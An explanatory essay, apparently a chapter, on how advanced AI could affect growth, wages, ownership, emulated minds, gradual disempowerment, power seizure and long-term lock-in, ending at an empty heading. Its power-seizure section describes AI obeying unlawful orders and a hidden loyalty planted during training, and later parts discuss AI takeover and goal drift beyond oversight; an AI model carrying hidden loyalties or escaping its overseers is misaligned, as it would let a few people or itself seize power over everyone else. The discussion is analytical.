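Economists who agree that AI will keep improving quickly still disagree about what it would do to the economy. In one prominent model, economic growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In another, it reaches 18% after about 20 years. The models differ mainly in whether some essential work remains that only people can do. Whether such work remains also matters for wages and political power, since employers and governments have always needed people's labour.

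### Growth and its bottlenecks

Suppose a firm makes furniture to order, one order at a time. The office staff spend five hours on the design and paperwork, and then the workshop staff spend five hours building the piece. If AI does the office work instantly, each order takes five hours instead of ten, and output doubles. If the office work had taken nine of the ten hours, output would rise tenfold. In both cases, the time it takes to build each piece limits output, however good the AI gets at office work.

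Economists measure this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The lower σ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Suppose machines can do certain tasks without limit, those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, and every other input stays as it was. If σ is below 1, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

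With σ = 0.5 this is simply 1 / (1 − *s*), which matches the furniture firm. Other values of σ give very different answers:

| σ | A third of tasks limitless | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times the output | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to the United States. Software makes up about 2% of output, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. They assume that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited amount of this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

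These results assume that nobody moves to the remaining work. If the ten office workers could join the workshop and build furniture as well as the people already there, each order would take two and a half hours, and output would quadruple instead of double. Retraining is rarely that easy, but the formula understates the gain wherever people can switch.

If machines can do every task, no human bottleneck remains, and an economy can grow just by building more machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this case. Each unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year, a tenth of the capital wears out, and people discount the future by 4% a year. They are also reluctant to cut back now in order to have more later, which the model represents by dividing by two. Growth settles at

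(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18% a year.

The 18% depends directly on the assumed yield. If a unit of capital yielded 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%.

Automating almost every task has a very different effect from automating all of them. If 5% of tasks stayed human forever, output at σ = 0.3 would still end up about 3.6 times as high, but growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Limited natural resources could stop growth even if machines did everything. When Korinek and Suh add a raw material in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, the economy in their model eventually stagnates.

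Jones and Tonetti's own projections start from the history of automation. If AI continues the past pattern, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. (An infinite income only means that the model has stopped describing anything real.)

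Both projections rely on an estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation went half as fast as this estimate implies, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics doubt that the past pattern will hold. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the dispute to these bottlenecks, or "weak links", and cites an economists' estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects "at least 30% growth by then". Historically, machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, a pace that leaves some tasks to people for a long time. A sufficiently general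 AI might take over many of those tasks at once. But it would also need capable robots, or the workshop would still limit the furniture firm's output.

### Slow diffusion and the evidence so far

Even where AI could remove a bottleneck, firms may take a long time to use it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, whatever the technology can do.

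The data for 2026 so far fit this view. Todd's review showed that AI has exceeded most forecasts without visibly changing GDP or employment. Even in July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives strong reasons to expect this pattern to continue for some time, even if AI's capabilities keep growing very rapidly.

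But such figures can't show that AI will remain a normal technology. When Jones and Tonetti extend the historical pattern, the first 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do everything or some tasks stay human forever. The data do count against their faster projection, which puts growth above 4% already.

Watching the kinds of work where firms can adopt AI most easily would be more informative. AI research is one, since the companies that build the models can use them at once. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If hospitals or law firms reported a similar speedup, the comparison with electricity would become much less convincing.

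In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects bottlenecks to hold growth back, but still predicts that AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones also warns that bottlenecks may slow the benefits but speed up the risks, because someone can do great damage by using AI to disable one essential system, such as the financial system, even if AI isn't good at much else.

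### Wages when machines compete for the work

Automating part of a job can raise its pay. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Jones explains that radiologists do much besides reading scans, so help with one task can make the rest of their work more valuable. Drivers for companies like Uber are in a weaker position because self-driving cars could take over the whole job.

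Korinek and Suh apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation takes tasks away from people, which pushes wages down. But it also makes investment in machines more profitable, and as the stock of machines grows, labor for the remaining human tasks becomes relatively scarce and better paid.

With their numbers, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and by 18% if machines take over 9%. Above 9%, investment can't keep up with automation, so wage growth slows. It falls to 12% a year when machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, and to zero when they take over 18%. At any faster pace, wages fall to a floor. So workers can gain from quite rapid automation, provided some human tasks always remain.

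The floor is what a machine would earn for the same work, a little over a third of the starting wage. Wages can fall to it well before machines can do every task. If the model's starting ratio of 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour stayed the same, wages would reach the floor once machines could do about 82% of tasks, because too few human-only tasks would remain to keep everyone busy.

| Korinek and Suh's scenario | What happens to human tasks | What happens to wages |
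|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remainder each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | None are left after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | None are left after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

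The AGI scenarios use Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of this work, stresses that the scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about how complex the hardest human tasks are. Nobody has measured that complexity, so the scenarios show what would follow from each assumption but not which assumption is likely to be right.

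Society could also decide to keep some work human. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### Who owns the machines

Low wages would matter less if most people lived on income from capital. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all useful work given enough computing power. Some of this work, such as producing energy or food, is a "bottleneck", meaning growth cannot continue without more of it. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is "supplementary", and the economy can keep growing without more of it. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and some supplementary work may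 be left to people alone.

People would still earn wages because their work would free computing power for other uses. But nobody could earn more than the cost of having a computer do the same work. As computing power grew without limit, output would grow with it but wages would not, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

How soon this would happen depends on how much computing the world builds. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, labour would keep most of the income for some time. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

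Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, while Korinek and Suh find that they collapse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Restrepo's result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo argues that workers could then always form a separate economy without AI and earn what they earned before. But workers today earn more because they use buildings, vehicles and other equipment, and AI firms might outbid a separate economy for these. Restrepo accepts that competition for other scarce resources breaks the argument about wages. Total income from everything except computing would still rise, but people who own only their labour could lose.

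How wages change during the transition to AI matters as well as where they end up. If AI could already do the work but computing power was scarce, wages would change gradually as more computing power became available. If computing power was plentiful and each new algorithm immediately automated another kind of work, some workers would suddenly lose much of their income while others briefly earned a large premium. A retraining scheme could cope much better with gradual change.

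Twenty years of 18% growth would multiply output 27-fold, so a 4% tax would then raise more than all of today's output to redistribute. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Whether the owners would agree to this is a political question, and workers would have to press for it after their labour had stopped being essential.

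### An economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that uploads, or emulated brains, arrive before anyone can design an equally capable AI. An upload could do a person's job, and anyone with the right hardware could copy it in moments, complete with its training.

Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer considers life worth living on a small income, so she agrees to let investors lend money to make copies of her. Each copy repays its loan from its wages, and investors keep funding new copies until the wage falls to the lowest level she will accept. Other lawyers then have to match her price or leave the profession. A few uploads like her would be enough to lower wages for all contract lawyers, including human ones.

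The uploads who accept the hardest lives get copied most, so selection spreads their values through the population. Hanson expects uploads to give up any comfort that doesn't make them more productive, and he expects some to see the deletion of a recent copy of themselves as little worse than forgetting a party.

In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson breaks an emulation's wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of copies, and any extra needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and a firm makes 100,000 copies, training adds only $10 to the cost of each.

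Growth would be extremely fast because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. *Brain emulation economies the next stage of human development* (2015), also by Hanson, suggests that the economy might double in a month, a week or even less. Most humans would have to retire, but could live comfortably on their investments.

In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the reasoning in Hanson's book on the subject "simply isn't very rigorous", even granting that emulation works. But he has also agreed with the core of the argument. After a conversation with Hanson, he wrote on Econlib that human consumption would stay well above subsistence, while intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist.

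People who own nothing would not share in this comfortable retirement. In 1994 Hanson advised people to swap some of their future wages for other assets, which is hard for anyone who spends their whole income. He also proposed taxing uploads and giving the money to those who lose out. The low wages depend on law as well as technology, since a government could limit the copying of uploads or set a minimum wage. It would need other countries to do the same, because uploads can work from anywhere with a computer and a connection.

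Most of this also applies to AI that does not come from a brain scan. A company can copy a trained model just as easily, and the effect on human wages would be similar. One important difference is that an emulation of a person is much more likely to care how it lives.

### Machines that may have interests of their own

If some AI systems can suffer or want things for their own sake, an economy that looks rich might contain billions of badly treated workers. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has such feelings or wants. Hanson observes that an upload must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original brain, and he expects many people to believe it does. The behaviour of current AI models is weaker evidence of feeling, because they learned to write about feelings from text that people wrote.

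Because emulations can be copied, a thief who stole one could run millions of copies and torture them into working. The Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* gives an example where an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100. Anyone who secretly enslaved one would save $90 a year, and inspectors would have to search every object that might hide a computer. The post proposes letting wages fall to near subsistence, so that slavery saves almost nothing. That would remove one motive for cruelty, but free emulations would earn barely enough to keep running.

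Political rights would be hard to extend to beings that can be copied. Whoever made a million copies could win elections if every copy could vote, but denying copies the vote might exclude most of the beings the law governed. Hanson thought treating uploads as property would be especially unwise, because groups that live and trade together are less likely to fight than when one segregates the other.

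A society that wrongly denied AI systems any protection could cause suffering on an enormous scale, while one that wrongly granted them property and votes could hand power to software without interests, or to the companies that train it. Protection from cruelty seems a safer first step than political rights, because people would lose much less if the protection turned out to be unnecessary.

### Losing influence bit by bit

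People could also lose control of society without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human participation. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People can vote or boycott a company, but they also have influence because these systems need them to function.

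In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the loss begins when AI can do a job better or more cheaply than a person. Firms that insist on human staff and close human oversight then lose business to firms that do not. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers must pay social contributions and observe minimum wages for people but not for software. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so fewer people will be able to do the work.

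As people earn less, they have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, since it no longer depends on their work. AI also shapes more of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that gain from replacing people can spend their profits on lobbying and on winning over the public, and the resulting laws bring them more profit.

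People might stay rich even as their share of the economy shrinks. If their total income doubled while output grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 2% or less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people can't afford even basic necessities.

It is easy to document how much societies depend on human labour now, but none has yet done without it. Oil states are perhaps the nearest parallel, and their record is mixed. Several governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens little say, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates that it would take 15 to 20 years for human institutions to become too weak to recover, or 25 to 35 years with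 some safeguards. This estimate adds little evidence because it comes from a simulation of a process that nobody has observed.

The most doubtful step in the argument is that AI would gain influence by doing the work. Shareholders do not run factories, but they collect the profits and can replace the managers. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners would keep control and everyone else would lose it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it properly. If so, making each system obey its owner would not be enough to keep the owners in control.

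### Resistance and branching paths

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats people as onlookers. The account includes many feedback loops that worsen the loss and hardly any that slow it. But people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

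Jedlička therefore expects shocks, reversals and different outcomes in different places. The European Union might cushion workers with its labour protections, and China's government might control both the technology and public debate about it. Within a country, people whose income depends on AI could form a political bloc against those who have lost their jobs because of AI.

The upheaval could even come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI. A bank run is similar. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before.

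This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline in people's influence, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and industry did mechanise. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early on, before many people had lost their jobs. A violent conflict might end with one side using AI to suppress the other.

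### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use AI to take power deliberately. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse an order, leak a plan or change sides. A leader whose AI systems could do their jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate. Such a seizure of power could happen within days and would leave particular people in charge, whereas gradual disempowerment would not require anyone to want power and might leave nobody in charge.

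The head of an AI company, a president or a general might be able to attempt to seize power using AI. They would need AI well ahead of what anyone else had, and it would have to obey unlawful orders. Someone with access to its training might also give it a loyalty that later users could not detect. A rapid acceleration in AI research would increase the danger by widening the lead of whoever had the most advanced AI.

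The best reason to doubt this is that several companies and countries have strong AI, and armies still need people to maintain and move their equipment. Rivals with similar systems could expose or resist a plot. This protection depends on the balance between them, and it would fail if one group pulled far ahead or if the leading groups worked together.

Putting all advanced AI under a single authority would reduce the competition that leads firms to replace people, but it would also create an obvious target for anyone who wanted to seize power. Spreading AI widely would make power harder to seize but would increase that competition. A few measures reduce both dangers, such as requiring several independent people to approve important uses of AI and training it to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. The stakes also depend on how long a regime that seized power with AI could last, which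 may be far longer than any past dictatorship.

### Longer lives and more money, but little more satisfaction

Even if people keep control and share the gains, they may not feel much better off. In June and July 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030 would affect health, growth and well-being. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the experts' median answers:

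| Measure | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | Not reported | 5% |

The growth forecast lies between the predictions of the economic models. At 5% a year, an advanced economy would double in size every 14 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%. The median expert gave a 10% chance that growth would reach at least 10%. In emerging and developing economies, growth would stay close to 6% even with rapid AI progress. Some panellists worried that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

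The forecasts show little change in life satisfaction. People around the world rate their lives at 5.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, and none exceeded 6.1, however fast AI advanced. Panellists pointed out that the score had barely changed through a financial crisis and a pandemic. Some expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose".

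Lives can improve while the score stays flat, because people may judge their lives against what they have come to expect. Someone who lives to 95 in good health might still answer 5. The score also doesn't count the lives saved from malaria. GDP misses some benefits too. The panel estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month, far more than most of them pay for it.

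Still, the forecasts give reason not to judge a future society by its wealth. Restrepo raises a related problem, which is that work makes people feel others would miss them if they stopped working. Jones is less worried, noting that people already choose to work less as they get richer, and that they may come to place more value on art, music and sport that involve other people. Retirement suits many people, but it usually follows decades in which others needed their work.

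### Where the mechanisms lead

Several of these societies could exist at once in different countries, or follow one another in the same place.

| Society | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Today's economy, growing slightly faster | Some essential tasks stay human for decades, or organisations adopt AI slowly |
| General wealth with little need to work | Machines do every essential task, and most people own capital or receive a share of its income |
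| Rich owners and poor workers | Machines do nearly every task, and ownership stays concentrated |
| Vast numbers of emulations on subsistence wages | Brain emulation works, copying is cheap, and the law allows it |
| People and AI systems sharing legal protection | Some AI systems have interests, and people find a way to recognise them without letting copies decide elections |
| Prosperity that people no longer direct | Competition rewards replacing people everywhere, owners cannot oversee their AI, and resistance comes too late |
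| Rule by a small group | One group has far stronger AI than its rivals, and the AI obeys unlawful orders |
| Open conflict, with countries going separate ways | Many people expect to lose their place and organise while they still have leverage |

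## Which features of a society could last

A group that seized power with AI might rule for ten years or for a million. How long it rules matters because the far future is a reason to prefer one society to another only if some difference between them lasts. Suppose two societies differ completely for the next century and then become indistinguishable. If civilization survives for a million years, the choice between them affects 0.01% of that time.

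### The arithmetic of lasting

If a feature of society has a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises that chance to 37%, but the feature will still almost certainly end within 10,000 years.

The outcome is very different if the danger keeps shrinking. Suppose the chance of ending is 1% in the first year and then falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Added up over all future years, these chances come to 1% / 0.1 = 10%, and the feature has about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. As with a civilization that might leave its present stage of development, the yearly chances have to add up to a finite number. How fast they fall also matters a great deal:

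| How much the yearly chance falls each year | Sum of all the yearly chances | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No limit | 0% |
| By a thousandth | 1,000% | 0.004% |
| By a hundredth | 100% | 37% |
| By a tenth | 10% | 90% |

No real institution is likely to reduce its yearly risk of ending to zero. If that risk stopped falling at one in a million, the institution would eventually end, but typically only after hundreds of thousands of years.

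In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a government could extend its hold on power in stages. The leaders of a new world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years. They could use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders would not need to start with the technology that eventually keeps them in power.

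Longer and longer periods would not be enough, however, to keep the leaders in power for ever. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they would eventually lose it, though they would have a 35% chance of still ruling after ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever.

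People usually say that a feature of society is locked in when it has become practically impossible to change. This leaves out cases where rulers could change their society at any time but never will. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) instead define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction counts, and so would groups of settlers leaving for space in different directions, if this made it permanently impossible for them to coordinate.

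On this definition, lock-in is a strong form of path-dependence, where later outcomes depend on how earlier events turned out. MacAskill thinks path-dependence is the more useful idea because there is no sharp line where lock-in begins. A path-dependent effect resolves the doubts about steering only if it could easily have gone the other way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's life, and makes a predictable difference to how good the future will be.

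### Why effects might wash out

Many people doubt that anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, could meet these conditions. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and societies may be as sensitive to small disturbances as the weather is. Tarsney (2020) turned this doubt into a model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future.

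In the model, someone puts the world into a better state, and the difference lasts until a "nullifying event", when either the better state ends or it would have come about by then anyway. If nullifying events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. In a later version of the paper, spending it on health programmes in poor countries gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is research on preventing pandemics, which might help humanity survive. Tarsney made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about this research, supposing that it raises the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by only two in 100 trillion. If people never leave Earth, and civilization produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the research is expected to yield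 about

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / *r*

years of healthy life. Thornley's *Summary* of the later version gives the rates below which the research does more good than the health programmes:

| Assumption | The yearly rate must be below | Average wait for a nullifying event |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other stars | 0.0135% | 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth | 0.0000012% | 83 million years |
| People stay on Earth, but the research is 5,000 times as effective and life there is worth 100 times as much | 0.6% | 170 years |

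Settling space helps so much because the volume settlers can reach grows with the cube of time. For some values of *r*, the research would be about 10,000 times as valuable if nullifying events were ten times rarer.

Nobody knows *r*, and this uncertainty favours long-run work. As with the society that might never change again, a small chance that *r* is very low can account for most of the probability that a difference lasts. The longer the period, the more that probability depends on the lowest rates that anyone takes seriously. Tarsney is uneasy about this because the argument may rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. According to Thornley, Tarsney considers the challenge "serious but not fatal".

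The survival of civilization is a favourable example, since extinction is hard to reverse. A note in the 2023 journal version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* says the model could also apply to efforts to improve political institutions or moral values. Such improvements seem much easier to undo.

Suppose a free country has a 1% chance each year of becoming an autocracy, and an autocracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming free. A country that starts out free is more likely to be free later than one that starts out as an autocracy, but this advantage shrinks by 2% a year. It falls from 100 percentage points to 13 after a century, and to almost nothing after 1,000 years. If free countries became perfectly secure, the advantage would still shrink by 1% a year, because autocracies would keep becoming free. So the choice between two kinds of government matters in the long run only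 if both would last. Tarsney likewise concludes that longtermists have strong reason to work on outcomes that are very stable and whose alternatives are also very stable.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less of a special case than people suppose. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of space. On these figures, our region would have only about a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives there, so its value depends on how human civilization compares with whatever would replace it. The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on the same kind of comparison, because the AI would probably build its own civilization. Someone who thinks either event would be bad for the far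 future is already judging which civilizations would be better.

This reply shows that the doubters are inconsistent if they make an exception for AI takeover, but it doesn't show that any institution will last. MacAskill also argues that society's constant change so far doesn't mean it will always keep changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. To know whether society will settle too, we have to look at what has kept it changing.

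### What machine intelligence could make last

Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I, who succeeded her, outlawed the Mass and punished people for not attending Anglican services. Mary had plenty of power, but no way to use it after she died. MacAskill and Finnveden and colleagues discuss this and several other causes of change that advanced technology might remove:

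| Cause of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler dies | Elizabeth I reversed Mary I's religious policy | Much longer lives, or AI that keeps the ruler's goals |
| Foreign powers intervene | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or technology that strongly favours defenders |
| Soldiers or officials rebel | Coups have toppled many governments | AI that does their work and stays loyal |
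| A new generation disagrees | Scientists often accept a new theory only once its older opponents have died | Parents or companies that design new minds to share their values |
| New inventions upset the old order | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A point at which nothing important is left to invent |

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill imagines a believer who edits their own mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith. This would be easiest for digital minds, whose beliefs and desires are stored as data that they could change directly.

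It is unclear how much difference each of these would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the problem of succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so a ruler who wanted to last would have to deal with several of these dangers.

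AI that preserves and enforces goals could help with most of them. Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and ask whether an institution run by such AGI could last. They break the problem into storing the goals, keeping the AI faithful to them, and fending off attacks.

Storing the goals is the easiest part. An institution can keep several copies of its data and follow the majority when they differ. If each copy has a 1% chance of error in some period, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of seven about 0.00003%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire can reach them all. An institution could also store an AI mind that understands what the founders wanted, and ask it about cases that no written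 constitution mentions.

Keeping the AI faithful is harder because it has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals even if no data are damaged. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state, have unchanged copies supervise the more experienced ones, and put difficult cases to many copies at once. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution instead of the Supreme Court.

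An institution that was still worried could forbid philosophical debate or even stop technological progress. Society would then stagnate, and if progress stopped too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armies could fend off attacks fairly easily. It could keep enough loyal AI systems to outnumber any opponents, watch for dangerous weapons and spread its resources across the planet. Finnveden and colleagues mention alien civilizations as the main exception. If no power dominated, two countries might still build AI together to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could check that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

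Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a society could last millions of years on Earth. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years. Both claims are about feasibility and give little indication of whether anyone would build such a society. The argument also depends on people learning how to give AI the goals they intend. A fairly simple version of this would be enough for an institution, since it would need only human-level AI and could check it with slow, expensive methods. But if people fail at this and keep building more capable AI, the likely result is rule by AI with goals nobody chose, which might last just as long.

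Nobody has tested any of this over even a decade, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. By the arithmetic above, an AI institution with an overlooked 0.1% yearly chance of failure would be sturdier than most governments in history but still very unlikely to last 10,000 years.

### Early claims on space

Settling space could make a distribution of power last, even if no one tries to preserve a set of values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims one first can keep it for as long as they like. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Owners might later trade or give away some star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

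This could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and small robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. People now capture only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so the estimate assumes that industry first expands enormously.

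The assumption about defence is harder to check. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. A lasting advantage would have to hold against every weapon anyone ever invents, and nobody can yet say what those will be.

MacAskill expects all these mechanisms together to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. A fall of a third would narrow the typical spread by about 18%, so most of today's uncertainty would remain in 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, but it is more moderate than the term "lock-in" may suggest.

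### When competition does the choosing

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explores the possibility that nobody will be in a position to decide what lasts. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

Farming seems to have spread in this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and nobody could have organised a worldwide decision to stop this.

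Digital minds could evolve much faster, because people could copy and modify them easily. Competition could wear away values, as it does for Hanson's emulated workers, who give up every comfort that doesn't make them more productive. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Settlers in space might similarly lose out to rivals who used all their resources to make more settlers.

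Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make the world worse. Many separate groups could agree to avoid those practices. Or defence could become so strong that a community could safely ignore its competitors.

Agreements can work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for places to fish, and moved along by one place each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Digital minds would be harder to police than fishing boats because anyone could run them on a hidden computer, but better ways of verifying agreements might help.

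If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at at least 12.5% (0.5³). To get this minimum below 1%, they would need to think each condition about 78% likely to hold even if the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might choose not to restrain competition or might collapse. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

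One objection is that modern societies keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi notes that, for example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate such practices, and that people are rich enough to keep them anyway. If invention slowed and populations grew until most people were poor again, competition would have enough time and be strong enough to eliminate them.

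Assadi's argument conflicts most directly with MacAskill's over what happens once there is nothing important left to invent. MacAskill expects society to become more stable, while Assadi expects competition to gain strength. Each could be right about a different kind of world. An end to invention would remove a source of challengers to a single government, but among many rivals it would give the most competitive way of life time to spread everywhere, after which it might last indefinitely.

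AI could also weaken the link between competing well and having particular values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some values would have less of an advantage over others if people could give AI any goal and AI were equally good at gaining resources whatever its goal. Someone who loves art could let AI compete as hard as possible for now, then use the resources it gains for art afterwards. This works only if the competition ends. Otherwise, people who keep postponing what they value will live much like people who value only growth.

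### When deliberate choice takes over

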